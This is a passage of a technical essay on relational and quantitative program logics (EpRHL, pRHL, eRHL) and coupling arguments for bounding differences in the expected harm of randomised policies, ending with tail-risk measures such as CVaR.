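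The theorem assumes that both programs stop with probability 1. If one program is more likely to stop than the other, their distributions have different total probabilities and no coupling exists. Aguirre and colleagues set the distance to infinity in that case, which is a safe overestimate. Endless loops are again the dangerous case, because the distance between two programs that both run forever is 0, even if one does unlimited harm and the other does none.

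### A calculus for pairs of runs

Finding a good coupling for two whole programs is hard, so proofs build one from couplings of individual random draws. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2017) introduces a relational logic called EpRHL for this purpose. EpRHL is used to prove bounds on expected sensitivity, which guarantee that if two runs start at distance z, some coupling of their final states has an expected distance of at most αz + β. These bounds combine when programs run in sequence. If the first program has a bound of 2z + 1 and the second has a bound of 3z, the sequence has a bound of 3(2z + 1) = 6z + 3.

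Aguirre and colleagues recast this as a backwards calculation like the one for single programs. A relational expectation is a function G that gives each pair of states a number from 0 to infinity, such as |h₁ − h₂|, where h₁ and h₂ are the values of h in the two runs. The calculus starts with G at the end of the program and works towards the beginning:

| Construct C | rpe⟦C⟧(G) |
|---|---|
| skip | G |
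| x := E | G with each run's own value of E in place of its x |
| x drawn from d | the smallest expected value of G over all couplings of the two draws |
| C₁ ; C₂ | rpe⟦C₁⟧(rpe⟦C₂⟧(G)) |
| if (φ) {C₁} else {C₂} | rpe⟦C₁⟧(G) if φ is true in both runs, rpe⟦C₂⟧(G) if it is false in both, otherwise ∞ |
| while (φ) {C₁} | the least X that equals rpe⟦C₁⟧(X) if φ is true in both runs, G if it is false in both, otherwise ∞ |

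The calculus compares two runs of the same program from different starting states, so to compare two policies we have to make the policy part of the state. Let k be 10 for policy A and 8 for policy B:

```
u := uniform(1..100);
h := 10 · [u ≤ k]
```

We start from G = |h₁ − h₂|, which the assignment turns into 10 · |[u₁ ≤ k₁] − [u₂ ≤ k₂]|. The rule for the draw takes the minimum over all couplings. Any particular coupling gives an upper bound on that minimum, so we don't have to compute it. With the obvious choice, u₁ = u₂, the two harms differ only when u is 9 or 10. This has probability 0.02, so the bound is 0.2.

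Loops again use an invariant I, which is now a function of both states. If executing the loop body once in both runs doesn't increase I on average, I is at least G where both runs have left the loop, and I is infinite where only one has left, then I is an upper bound for the whole loop. The proof is still by Park induction.

The ordinary calculus could in principle compute the expected value of |h − h′| after running the program and then a copy of it with renamed variables. But the copy makes its own draws, so the runs are independent and the answer for A and B is 1.64. Aguirre and colleagues reject this approach as impractical for other reasons too, including that the loop invariants may have to express the independence of the two runs.

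Their language has random draws but no nondeterministic choice, so this calculus cannot be used to compare two policies facing an adversary unless the adversary's behaviour is written into the program.

### Why the calculus gives only upper bounds

For a single program without nondeterministic choice, the backwards calculation gives the exact expected value. One would like the relational version to give the exact Kantorovich distance. Aguirre and colleagues show with two short programs that no step-by-step calculation can do so:

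```
first:   if (b) {x := coin} else {y := coin}
second:  if (b) {y := coin} else {x := coin}
```

Here, coin is a fair draw of 0 or 1. Suppose we run `first; second` twice, with b true in run 1 and false in run 2. Run 1 draws x and then y, while run 2 draws y and then x. Let G be 1 if the runs differ in x or y and 0 if they agree on both. Within each run, x and y end up as independent fair coins, so the final distributions of x and y are identical and the exact distance is 0.

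The calculation works backwards, starting with `second`. At that point, run 1 has its x and is about to draw y, while run 2 has its y and is about to draw x. To agree at the end, run 1 must draw the same y that run 2 has, and run 2 must draw the same x that run 1 has. Each of these has probability 1/2. The best coupling makes both happen or neither, so the runs still disagree with probability 1/2. This is true whatever values the first draws produced, so no coupling of those draws can improve it, and the step-by-step answer is 1/2.

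The coupling that attains 0 has to match each run's first draw with the other run's second. A step-by-step coupling can't do this, because each new draw has to remain a fair coin given everything that has already happened in both runs.

The calculus therefore computes an upper bound. Couplings of successive steps can always be joined into a coupling of the whole program, though not necessarily the best one. Aguirre and colleagues prove that whenever their calculation gives a finite number, some coupling of the final states has an expected gap no larger than that number.

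How much precision is lost by pairing runs depends on the program. In one of their examples, a random walk on strings of N bits flips one randomly chosen bit at each step or, with probability 1/(N + 1), none. They use the coupling method to bound the total variation distance between two runs from above, and the ordinary calculus to bound it from below. With r = (N − 1)/(N + 1), the distance after K steps is at most N · rᴷ for any two starting strings and at least rᴷ for the worst pair. The bounds differ by a factor of N, so for 100 bits the upper bound takes about 230 more steps than the lower bound to fall to any given level. For a shuffle that swaps randomly chosen cards, their proof shows that on the order of N² log N swaps are enough to mix N cards well. An older proof by Aldous, which analyses the process as a whole, shows that on the order of N² are enough. They suggest that a cleverer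 coupling or invariant might close that gap.

### When the two runs branch differently

The infinity in the rules for conditionals and loops matters more in practice. Suppose we write the program for A and B with a conditional:

```
u := uniform(1..100);
h := 0;
if (u ≤ k) {h := 10}
```

This program behaves the same as before, but the bound is now infinite. When u is 9 or 10, policy A's run enters the branch and policy B's does not. A enters with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.08, so under any coupling of the draws, the runs branch differently with probability at least 0.02. Multiplying any positive probability by infinity gives infinity, so no other coupling makes the bound finite.

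The rule is this strict because the two branches may have different probabilities of stopping, in which case no coupling exists. If the branch is certain to stop, Aguirre and colleagues use a less strict rule. They hold one run's state fixed while the other run executes the branch, and use the ordinary weakest pre-expectation for the run that executes it. When u is 9, B's h stays at 0 while A's becomes 10, so the gap is 10. The gap is also 10 when u is 10, and the average over all 100 values is again 0.2.

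They have a similar rule for loops that run for different numbers of rounds. Both loops must stop with probability 1, and the probability that a loop is still running after i rounds, multiplied by the largest gap possible by then, must approach 0 as i grows. One of their examples counts successes in N independent trials. We can read this as comparing the harm done by a robot that makes N₁ trips with the harm done by one that makes N₂, where each trip breaks a crate with probability p. The rule proves that the expected numbers of broken crates differ by at most p · |N₁ − N₂|, which is the exact difference. For 100 and 90 trips with p = 1/10, the difference is one crate.

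These rules matter for AI policies because two policies that choose different actions will usually take different branches. Aguirre and colleagues say that their rules don't cover every such program and that a complete method was still an open problem. A later logic called eRHL makes progress on that problem.

### Changing one training example

Aguirre and colleagues also apply the calculus to learning algorithms. Here the program is the training procedure, and the two runs differ in their training data or starting point.

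Stochastic gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks. It adjusts a list of parameters w using a loss function, which scores from 0 to 1 how badly w handles an example. Each step draws one of n training examples at random and moves w in the direction that lowers the loss on that example, by an amount that depends on a step size αₜ. The algorithm is called ε-uniformly stable if changing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε.

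Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable in this sense. Barthe and colleagues formalised the result in EpRHL and checked the proof by machine in the proof assistant EasyCrypt, and Aguirre and colleagues then found a simpler derivation. It has three assumptions:

- The loss is convex in w (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), and moving w by a distance s changes the loss by at most L · s.
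- Moving w by a distance s changes the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each step, by at most β · s.
- No step size is larger than 2/β.

The coupling makes both runs draw the example at the same position in their training sets. With probability 1 − 1/n the example is the same in both sets. Both runs then take a step on the same convex function, and the assumptions ensure that this moves their parameters no further apart. With probability 1/n they draw the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2αₜL. Each step therefore adds at most 2αₜL/n to the expected distance. The invariant is the current distance plus everything the remaining steps can add:

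$$I \;=\; \|w_1-w_2\| + \frac{2L}{n}\sum_{j=t}^{T-1}\alpha_j,$$

with an infinite value if the two runs have completed different numbers of steps. Both runs start from the same parameters, so after T steps the expected distance is at most the sum alone. Multiplying by L converts distance into loss:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}_1]-\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}_2]\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_t.$$

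With L = 1, 50,000 examples and a constant step size of 0.01, training for 50,000 steps gives a bound of 0.02. Ten times as many steps give 0.2. After 2.5 million steps the bound reaches 1 and is useless, since the loss never exceeds 1.

The bound holds for every example, even one chosen to be as bad as possible. If the loss measures harm on a given input, someone who tampers with one training example can raise the expected harm on that input by at most the bound. Stability also limits overfitting, so on average a stable algorithm does about as well on new examples from the same source as on its training set.

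That does not yet amount to a claim about a trained system. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same dangerous parameters is perfectly stable, with ε = 0. The expected loss is also an average over the random draws during training, whereas a developer usually deploys the result of one training run. The proof also doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex. Hardt and colleagues have a separate result for non-convex losses. According to *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), it allows the number of training steps to grow slightly faster than the number of examples without harming generalisation.

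Another example in Aguirre and colleagues' paper changes the loss function instead of the data, which is closer to the worry that a developer has specified the wrong objective. The example uses projected gradient descent, here without random draws, which keeps the parameters within a fixed region. If the gradients of the two loss functions never differ by more than γ, and step t has size at most α/t, then after T steps the two sets of parameters are at most αγT^(αβ+1) apart. A small error in the objective therefore has a limited effect, but the limit grows faster than the number of steps. The result also gives no useful limit when the objective is badly wrong, because γ is then large.

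### Forgetting the initial guess

The other learning example, TD(0), comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. TD(0) estimates how much reward a fixed policy will collect from each state of its environment, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 per step. In each round, it goes through every state i, draws an action from the policy, and observes a reward r and a next state j. It then updates its estimate V[i] to

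$$(1-\alpha)\cdot V[i] + \alpha\cdot(r+\gamma\cdot V[j]),$$

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The first estimates are guesses, so it is natural to ask how long they continue to matter.

We couple two runs with different initial guesses so that they draw the same actions, rewards and next states. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the rewards and leaves (1 − α) times the gap at state i plus αγ times the gap at the next state j. If D is the largest gap at any state, the new gap is at most kD, where k = 1 − α + αγ is below 1. After N rounds, the expected largest gap is therefore at most kᴺ times the initial one. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, k is 0.99, and 500 rounds reduce the gap to less than 1% of its initial size.

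Unlike the bound for gradient descent, this one improves the longer the algorithm runs. The coupling comes from Amortila, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They prove that with a constant step size the estimates converge to a unique stationary distribution, so an individual run can keep fluctuating instead of settling on one set of numbers. They use the same method for several other algorithms, including Q-learning, which learns how good each action is. Aguirre and colleagues verified only the version for TD(0) with a fixed policy, and they assumed that each round updates all states together.

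If the rewards are harm scores, TD(0) estimates the discounted expected harm of a policy, but the proof shows only that the initial guess stops mattering. Because the rewards cancel, the bound would be the same if the harm sensor were broken and always reported 0. The estimates from both runs would then approach zero, even if the policy were harmful.

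## When every true bound on a difference can be proved

The pairing calculus of Aguirre and colleagues can give a bound of 1/2 on the difference between two runs whose final distributions are identical, so some true bounds have no proof in it. A logic is complete for a given kind of statement if every true statement of that kind has a proof. The first substantial completeness theorems for relational logics about random programs came only in 2024.

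### Matching draws one for one

Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella Béguelin introduced pRHL (probabilistic relational Hoare logic) in 2009 to check proofs in cryptography. Its assertions are true or false. A judgment {R} C ~ D {S} means that whenever the starting states of C and D satisfy the relation R, some coupling of their final distributions gives positive probability only to pairs that satisfy S. *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* (2015) made the link to couplings explicit. If S is equality of the final states, the judgment means that C and D have the same distribution of outcomes.

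Here are two programs for which that is true:

```
one_draw:   w := uniform({0,1} × {0,1})
two_flips:  x := coin; y := coin; w := (x, y)
```

Both programs set w to each of the four pairs with probability 1/4, yet pRHL cannot prove that they agree on w. Its rule for random draws requires a one-to-one matching between the possible results of a draw on the left and those of a draw on the right. The single draw has four results and each coin has two, so no matching exists. Treating a draw on its own doesn't help, because pRHL then requires the assertion to hold for every result. If w already has a value on the left, a proof that treats the flip of y on its own would have to show that w = (x, y) both for y = 0 and for y = 1.

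*A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic* (Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and another in which the number of draws is random. One program draws from a set until the result falls outside a forbidden subset, and the other draws directly from the remaining elements. For example, rolling a die again whenever it lands on 6 gives the same distribution as drawing uniformly from 1 to 5, but pRHL cannot prove this either. The proof assistant EasyCrypt, which implements pRHL, has extra techniques for moving or merging draws, but some true judgments still cannot be proved with them.

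*Relational Proofs for Quantum Programs* (2019) notes that relational Hoare logic is complete for deterministic programs that terminate, given enough rules that treat one program at a time, but that its probabilistic counterpart, pRHL, is not. The incompleteness therefore comes from randomness rather than from pairing programs. This is a problem for comparing policies, which seldom make the same number of random draws.

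### Numerical judgments

Avanzini and colleagues' logic, eRHL, replaces the two relations with relational expectations. A judgment {φ} C ~ D {ψ} means that for every pair of starting states, some coupling of the final distributions gives ψ an expected value no larger than the value of φ at that pair. eRHL can still express true-or-false conditions with the notation P | φ, which equals φ where P is true and infinity elsewhere.

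To handle programs that stop with different probabilities, eRHL adds an outcome ★, meaning "never stops", to each distribution so that both have total probability 1. Pairs that contain ★ contribute 0 to the expected value of ψ.

The rules come in two versions:

| Construct | Both programs together | One program alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | substitute in both states | substitute in that program's state |
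| Random draw | average over any chosen coupling of the two draws | average over the draw |
| Conditional | both programs must take the same branch | treat each branch separately |
| Loop | both loops must run in step, with an invariant for pairs of states | an invariant that one pass does not increase on average |

A proof can switch between the columns at any point. pRHL has one-sided rules too, but what makes them useful here is that a draw turns into an average. To prove that one_draw and two_flips agree, take any pair z and start from

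$$\psi = [w_1 = z] + [w_2 \neq z].$$

Working back through one_draw alone turns the first term into 1/4, and doing the same through two_flips alone turns the other into 3/4. The total is 1, so one_draw is no more likely than two_flips to produce z. Since this holds for all four pairs and both sets of probabilities sum to 1, the distributions are equal.

The same argument applies to the program on which the pairing calculus returned 1/2. Each run ends in any given combination of values of x and y with probability 1/4, so the sum is again 1 and the distance between the runs is 0.

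For the die, fix a number *a* from 1 to 5. The loop needs an invariant equal to the probability that the final roll is *a*. This is 1 if the current roll is *a*, 1/5 if it is 6, and 0 otherwise. After a 6, the next roll is *a* with probability 1/6 and 6 with probability 1/6, so the invariant's average value after one pass is 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 1/5 = 1/5, as required.

### Post-expectations that split

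The post-expectation in the coin proof is a sum of one term about the left program and one about the right. Avanzini and colleagues prove that eRHL is complete for all such sums, provided both programs stop with probability 1. If f and g are expectations on single states, then

$$\{\varphi\}\; C \sim D\; \{f(\sigma_1)+g(\sigma_2)\}\ \text{has a proof} \iff \mathbb{E}_C(f)+\mathbb{E}_D(g)\le\varphi$$

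where the inequality has to hold for all pairs of starting states. The reason is simple once stated. The expected value of a sum depends only on the two separate distributions, so every coupling gives the same answer and there is no need to search for a good one. The proof can run through C alone and then through D alone.

A comparison bound on harm fits this form after one adjustment. We want to prove that policy A does at most δ more expected harm than policy B, but the difference H(σ₁) − H(σ₂) can be negative, and eRHL's expectations cannot. If harm never exceeds 10, we can count the harm that B avoids:

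$$\{10+\delta\}\; A \sim B\; \{H(\sigma_1) + (10 - H(\sigma_2))\}.$$

By the theorem, this can be proved exactly when $\mathbb{E}_A(H) + 10 - \mathbb{E}_B(H) \le 10 + \delta$. For the policies with expected harms 1.0 and 0.8, the left side is 10.2, so the smallest provable δ is 0.2. Avanzini and colleagues use the same technique with a cap of 1 to compare the probabilities of two events.

The encoding also works where the expected gap between paired outcomes did not help. Policy A and the policy that always does 1 unit of harm have the same expected harm, but the expected gap was 1.8 under every coupling. With the encoding, the sum is 1 + 10 − 1 = 10, which gives δ = 0, and swapping the policies also gives δ = 0.

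If the proof amounts to two separate calculations, why have a relational logic at all? Because the programs often share code that nobody wants to analyse. Suppose both policies first run the same complicated route planner. On a route r, policy B then does 10 units of harm with some probability p(r), and policy A does so with probability p(r) + 0.02. Whatever the route, the sum is

$$10\cdot(p(r)+0.02) + 10 - 10\cdot p(r) = 10.2.$$

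A two-sided proof runs the planner in step on both sides, with the same random draws, and then handles the rest of each policy separately. It establishes δ = 0.2 without calculating how often the planner picks each route. Two separate analyses would need those frequencies, or at least bounds on them that are tight in opposite directions.

### What the theorem requires

Only the baseline's harm, H(σ₂), needs a cap, because 10 − H(σ₂) must be at least 0. H(σ₁) can be arbitrarily large. If the baseline's harm has no upper limit, we can replace it with min(H, 10), which understates the baseline's harm and so can only make δ too large.

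Take the restart loop from earlier, where each attempt fails with probability 0.2 at a cost of 2 units, and compare it with a hastier version that fails with probability 0.25. Their expected harms are 0.5 and 2/3, so the true difference is about 0.16667. For the hasty loop, the invariant h + 2/3 works while the restart is unfinished. For the baseline, the invariant has to bound the expected value of 10 − min(h, 10). While the restart is unfinished and h is an even number up to 10, it can be

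$$10 - h - 0.5\cdot\bigl(1 - 0.2^{(10-h)/2}\bigr),$$

which is 9.50016 at h = 0. The sum is about 10.16683, so eRHL proves δ = 0.16683. A cap of 20 would bring the error below one ten-millionth. The two loops usually run for different numbers of rounds, and the proof never has to line them up.

Termination is a more serious condition. If B runs forever, every pair of outcomes contains ★, so the expected value of the post-expectation is 0 and the judgment is valid with δ = −10. As a comparison bound, this would mean that A does 10 units less harm than a program that never reaches a final state. eRHL cannot rule this out itself, because its judgments are upper bounds, and "stops with probability 1" is a lower bound on a probability. Avanzini and colleagues leave the termination proof to other methods. The proof is easy for the restart loop, because the probability of n failures in a row is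 0.2ⁿ, which tends to 0. Part of the difficulty of proving lower bounds has therefore moved into the termination proof.

The distributions also have to be discrete, so the theorem doesn't cover a policy that adds noise from an exact bell curve, though it does cover a version that rounds the noise to a grid. eRHL is also complete only relative to the mathematics of expected values, because its assertions can be any functions and its rule for strengthening or weakening them accepts any true inequality. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists once someone can establish facts such as $\mathbb{E}_A(H) + 10 - \mathbb{E}_B(H) \le 10.2$, but it provides no method for finding invariants.

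### Strassen's theorem and its extensions

Some relational requirements are not sums, such as "the paired outcomes differ with probability at most 0.02". These involve a choice of coupling, which is where pRHL got stuck. Avanzini and colleagues handle them with a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965, in a version that allows for a small error ε. Let R be a relation between outcomes, and for an event E, let R(E) be the set of outcomes related to at least one member of E. A coupling that breaks R with probability at most ε exists exactly when

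$$\mu_1(E) \le \mu_2(R(E)) + \varepsilon \quad\text{for every event } E.$$

The condition no longer involves couplings. For each E, it compares a probability under one program with a probability under the other, so it can be written as a bound on a sum, a form for which eRHL is complete, with post-expectation [σ₁ ∈ E] + [σ₂ ∉ R(E)] and pre-expectation 1 + ε.

For policies A and B, let R be equality of harm. The only possible harms are 0 and 10, so there are four events. A's probability minus B's is 0 for the impossible event, −0.02 for "harm is 0", 0.02 for "harm is 10" and 0 for the certain event. The largest difference is 0.02, which is the total variation distance found earlier. With 20 possible outcomes, there would be over a million events. A proof can leave the set E as a variable instead of checking each event, but its argument must then work for every set.

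Through this translation, eRHL can prove every true pRHL judgment about programs that stop with probability 1. It also exactly characterises total variation distance and differential privacy, including the privacy of a randomised survey method that an earlier logic designed for privacy could not handle.

Strassen's theorem covers relations that are true or false. Its numerical counterpart is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which deals with any bounded gap function G:

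$$\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[G] \;=\; \sup_{f,\,g}\;\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_1}[f]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_2}[g]\bigr),$$

where μ ranges over all couplings and f and g over bounded functions with f(σ₁) + g(σ₂) ≤ G(σ₁, σ₂) everywhere. Barthe, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality*, use it to show that eRHL is complete for every bounded post-expectation, again for programs that stop with probability 1. Avanzini and colleagues had already used the duality to characterise the Kantorovich distance, without drawing this conclusion.

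*Complete Relational Logic for Infinite-Dimensional Quantum Programs with Unbounded Assertions* (Barthe, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for the 2026 LICS conference on logic, removes the upper bound on G. It reduces the core of the logic to three rules, which compute weakest pre-expectations, strengthen or weaken assertions, and apply duality. Together these rules prove every valid judgment whose assertions have a lower bound, which could include judgments about the average gap between two counts of broken crates over loops of unlimited length. In a comparison of harms, the baseline H(σ₂) still needs its cap, because otherwise H(σ₁) − H(σ₂) has no lower bound.

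Their running example compares a draw that gives 1 with probability 1/4 with the product of two fair coin flips. Suppose f(x) + g(y, y′) ≤ 0 whenever x = y · y′. Three of the four coin results have product 0 and one has product 1, so adding the four inequalities and dividing by 4 gives

$$\tfrac34 f(0) + \tfrac14 f(1) + \tfrac14\sum_{y,y'} g(y,y') \le 0.$$

By duality, some coupling therefore makes the two results always agree.

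### Bounds for unknown code

Proofs so far have required knowing the code of both programs. Cryptographers can't assume that, because a security claim has to cover every attack, including those nobody has thought of. Avanzini and colleagues add calls to an adversary, a procedure with unknown code. It can read and write only the variables on a given list, and otherwise acts through an oracle, a procedure with known code that it can call with arguments of its choice. A judgment about a program with an adversary is valid only if it is true for all adversary code that follows these restrictions.

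The adversary rule compares an adversary connected to one oracle with the same adversary connected to another. Suppose the invariant doesn't depend on anything the adversary can write, and that, given the same argument, both oracles return the same answer and don't increase the invariant on average. If the adversary's own random draws are coupled to be equal, both copies make the same calls in the same order, so the invariant holds for the whole run and we only need to examine the oracles in the proof.

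In practice, the oracles may occasionally give different answers. With the full rule, a proof can specify a bad event after which the two runs can behave differently. From then on, the proof uses a simpler invariant, often the constant 1.

The switching lemma, which *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) calls a popular benchmark for computer-aided cryptography, illustrates the rule. An adversary may ask an oracle Q different questions and must then guess whether the oracle is a random function or a random permutation. A random function answers each new question with a uniform draw from n values, while a random permutation draws only from the values it has not yet used.

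The oracles differ only if the function repeats an earlier answer. After i questions, the next answer is a repeat with probability i/n. The proof couples the two draws so that they agree unless that happens, and its invariant is the total probability of repeats still to come. At the start, this is

$$\frac{0+1+\dots+(Q-1)}{n} = \frac{Q(Q-1)}{2n}.$$

With Q = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the total variation distance between the adversary's outputs is at most 9,900/2,000,000 = 0.00495, however the adversary works. If its output led to at most 10 units of harm, replacing one oracle with the other would change expected harm by at most 0.0495. The bound grows with the square of Q and becomes useless at 1,415 questions, where it passes 1.

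Older proofs of the lemma in pRHL first show that the oracles agree unless a repeat occurs, and then bound the probability of a repeat by an argument outside the logic. A proof in eRHL handles both steps with a single invariant.

All such bounds depend on what the interface hides. *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that stores a fair coin flip and gives an unknown procedure two operations, one that flips the coin again and one that turns it over. The procedure can use them any number of times but can't read the coin. If the procedure finishes, the coin is still fair. With read access, it could force heads every time by turning the coin over whenever it showed tails. An adversary who moves after the coin has landed is therefore harmless if the result stays hidden. Li and colleagues' logic proves probability bounds for one program rather than comparing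 two, but it covers richer programming languages than eRHL, with functions that take other functions as arguments and share memory with them. *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (2025) develops a relational logic for such languages.

### Proof assistants

Avanzini and colleagues named an implementation in EasyCrypt as future work. EasyCrypt already had eHL, a logic for expected values in one program, which *Hopping Proofs of Expectation-Based Properties* (Avanzini, 2024) combines with pRHL. That is enough to prove a comparison bound whose two sides can be analysed separately. If one proof shows that A's expected harm is at most 1.0 and another shows that the expected value of 10 − H under B is at most 9.2, adding the two bounds shows that A's expected harm exceeds B's by at most 0.2.

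Tuma, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe *VCVio*, a cryptography library for the proof assistant Lean that contains a numerical relational logic modelled on eRHL. They wrote a significant share of it with the help of AI coding agents and automated proof search. VCVio's *Quantitative Relational Program Logic (eRHL)* includes rules for sequencing and for weakening assertions, and expresses total variation distance in terms of the logic.

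VCVio's *Core eRHL Definitions* take the largest expected value over all couplings, whereas Avanzini and colleagues' judgments bound the smallest from above. Taking the largest value suits quantities that should be large, such as the probability that two runs agree. For policies A and B, that probability is at most 0.98, and 1 − 0.98 gives the distance of 0.02. A bounded harm gap can be handled the same way by subtracting it from its cap.

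According to VCVio's *Machine-Checked Cryptographic Proofs in Lean*, the library also contains a proof of a bound over all adversaries for a real system, one version of the US digital signature standard SLH-DSA. The proof shows that an attacker who takes at most q steps, counting signing requests and hash computations, forges a signature with probability at most q/2¹²⁷. It allows up to 2⁶⁴ signing requests and treats the hash function as a random oracle, which no actual hash function is.

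## Which notions of harm the language can express

So far, any function from states to non-negative numbers could serve as a harm function. A verification tool, however, can only work with harm functions written in a fixed notation. If the notation can express a harm function, it should also be able to express the expected harm at the start of the program.

### A notation that survives the calculation

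Batz and colleagues constructed such a notation in their 2020 paper on relative completeness. Its expressions start from arithmetic on program variables, which hold non-negative rational numbers. One can add two expressions, multiply an expression by an arithmetic term or an indicator [φ], and take the supremum or infimum of an expression over all values of a variable. The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. It lets the notation express irrational numbers, which no variable can hold. For example, the supremum over x of [x · x < 2] · x is √2.

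Their theorem covers programs without nondeterministic choice. If f has an expression in the notation, so does wp⟦C⟧(f), for every such program C. This is easy to see for programs without loops, because the rules only substitute, add and multiply. The rule for loops asks for a least fixed point, which the notation has no symbol for, so the proof replaces it with a sum over runs:

$$\mathrm{wp}[\![\text{while}\,(\varphi)\,\{C\}]\!](f)(\sigma_0) \;=\; \sup_{k}\sum_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k}[\neg\varphi](\sigma_k)\cdot f(\sigma_k)\cdot\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\Pr(\sigma_i\to\sigma_{i+1}).$$

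Each run is a list of states and contributes its probability times the value of f at its last state. A run that has left the loop stays in the same state, so the sum for length k includes all shorter runs.

The notation has no sums over lists of states either, and the rest of the proof builds them in three steps:

- Gödel showed in 1931 that one natural number can encode a whole list of numbers, with an arithmetical formula that picks out each entry. Batz and colleagues encode a state as a list of rationals and a run as a list of states. The sum over runs becomes a sum over natural numbers that skips those which encode no run.
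- The probability of moving from one state to the next is the pre-expectation of an indicator, "the next state is τ", through one pass of the loop body. The body is a smaller program, so by induction this probability already has an expression.
- The terms of the sum may be irrational, so no variable can store them. The proof replaces each real number with the rationals below it (its Dedekind cut), encodes a list of partial sums of such rationals as another natural number, and takes the supremum over all such lists. Products work the same way.

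The consequence is what Stephen Cook called relative completeness in 1978. To check that expected harm is at most g, one can mechanically write an expression for the expected harm and compare it with g. Every true bound then has a proof, provided that someone can settle the inequality between the two expressions. Ordinary Hoare logic is complete in the same qualified sense. This result is stronger than the completeness of eRHL, where assertions can be any functions, because here both sides of the inequality are finite pieces of text.

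Batz and colleagues' construction doesn't make proofs easy to find. One of their examples is a loop that runs while a variable c is 1, each time adding 1 to x and then stopping with probability 1/2. The construction gives an expression so large that they abbreviate most of it, although the same function can be written as x + [c = 1] · 2. The long expression only restates the sum over all runs, so comparing it with a bound is as hard as the original problem, and no algorithm can settle all such comparisons. Somebody still has to find the short expression, which means finding an invariant.

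The theorem also does not cover adversaries. Batz and colleagues say it is not obvious how to add nondeterministic choice to their encoding, and that the unlimited choice needed for programs that allocate memory seems even harder to add. For programs without loops and with only linear arithmetic, *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) gives an algorithm that computes the highest and lowest expected values in closed form, even with unlimited choice.

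The probability of any particular final state is a pre-expectation. Without nondeterministic choice, expectations therefore determine the whole distribution of final states, and any notion of harm that depends only on this distribution can be expressed with some extra work. Notions that depend on anything else require a different program.

### Rare catastrophes

Suppose one policy does 100 units of harm with probability 0.01 and otherwise none, while another always does exactly 1 unit. Both have expected harm 1. Few people would call them equally safe, and other measures separate them:

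| Measure | Rare catastrophe | Certain small harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of 100 units or more | 0.01 | 0 |
| Second moment, the expected value of H² | 100 | 1 |
| Variance | 99 | 0 |
| Harm at the edge of the worst 5% of cases | 0 | 1 |
| Average harm over the worst 5% of cases | 20 | 1 |

The language can already express the event probability and the second moment, using the post-expectations [H ≥ 100] and H². *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) calculates several such quantities for one small program. If x is 1 at the start, the final value of y is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Otherwise, y is 0 with probability 4/5 and 3 with probability 1/5. In the first case, y has mean 1 and second moment 2, and in the second it has mean 3/5 and second moment 9/5.

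The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, which gives 1 and 1.44, so the start with the lower mean has the larger variance. An upper bound on the variance therefore needs an upper bound on the second moment and a lower bound on the mean, and the lower bound again requires all the extra conditions that Hark and colleagues impose. To limit catastrophes, the second moment alone is enough. Since H² is at least 10,000 whenever H is at least 100, the probability of that much harm is at most the second moment divided by 10,000. This bound is 0.01 for the first policy, which is the exact probability, and 0.0001 for the second.

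The language can also express how bad an accident is expected to be if one happens. This is a conditional expected value, which *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023) expresses as one pre-expectation divided by another. For the rare catastrophe, it is 1/0.01 = 100. Proving an upper bound on this ratio requires a lower bound on its denominator, so the harder kind of proof is needed here too.

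The last two rows of the table, value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR), come from finance. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, define them for payoffs, where low values are bad, so for harm we reverse the signs. Value at risk is the harm at the edge of the worst fraction p of cases, here 5%. By this measure, the rare catastrophe is the safer policy, because it fills only 1% of cases and the edge of the worst 5% falls among the harmless ones. CVaR is the average harm over the worst 5%. When cases tie at the edge, the average includes only as many of them as fit in the 5%, which here gives (0.01 · 100 + 0.04 · 0)/0.05 = 20. Averaging over every case at least as bad as the edge would wrongly include all cases and give 1.

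CVaR looks like a property of the distribution that no single post-expectation could capture, since the edge of the worst cases isn't known in advance. There is a way round this. For any threshold t,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(H) \;\le\; t + \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl(\max(0, H-t)\bigr).$$

Harm never exceeds t plus its excess over t, so its average over any fraction p of the cases is at most t plus the overall expected excess divided by p. For the worst fraction p, this bound is exact when t is the value at risk. The bound holds for every t, but a poor choice can make it loose, so one can try several values and keep the lowest bound. With t = 0, the bound is 1/0.05 = 20 for both the rare catastrophe and the certain small harm. For the certain small harm, t = 1 gives the correct value of 1.

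The restart loop shows how this works in a proof. Each attempt fails with probability 0.2, at a cost of 2 units, and the expected harm is 0.5. Take p = 0.05, t = 2 and the post-expectation max(0, h − 2). While the restart is unfinished, the invariant is 0.1 if h = 0 and h − 1.5 if h is an even number from 2 upwards. At h = 0, a success leaves no excess and a failure leads to h = 2, so one pass gives 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. From h = 2 upwards it gives

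$$0.8\cdot(h-2) + 0.2\cdot(h+2-1.5) = h-1.5.$$

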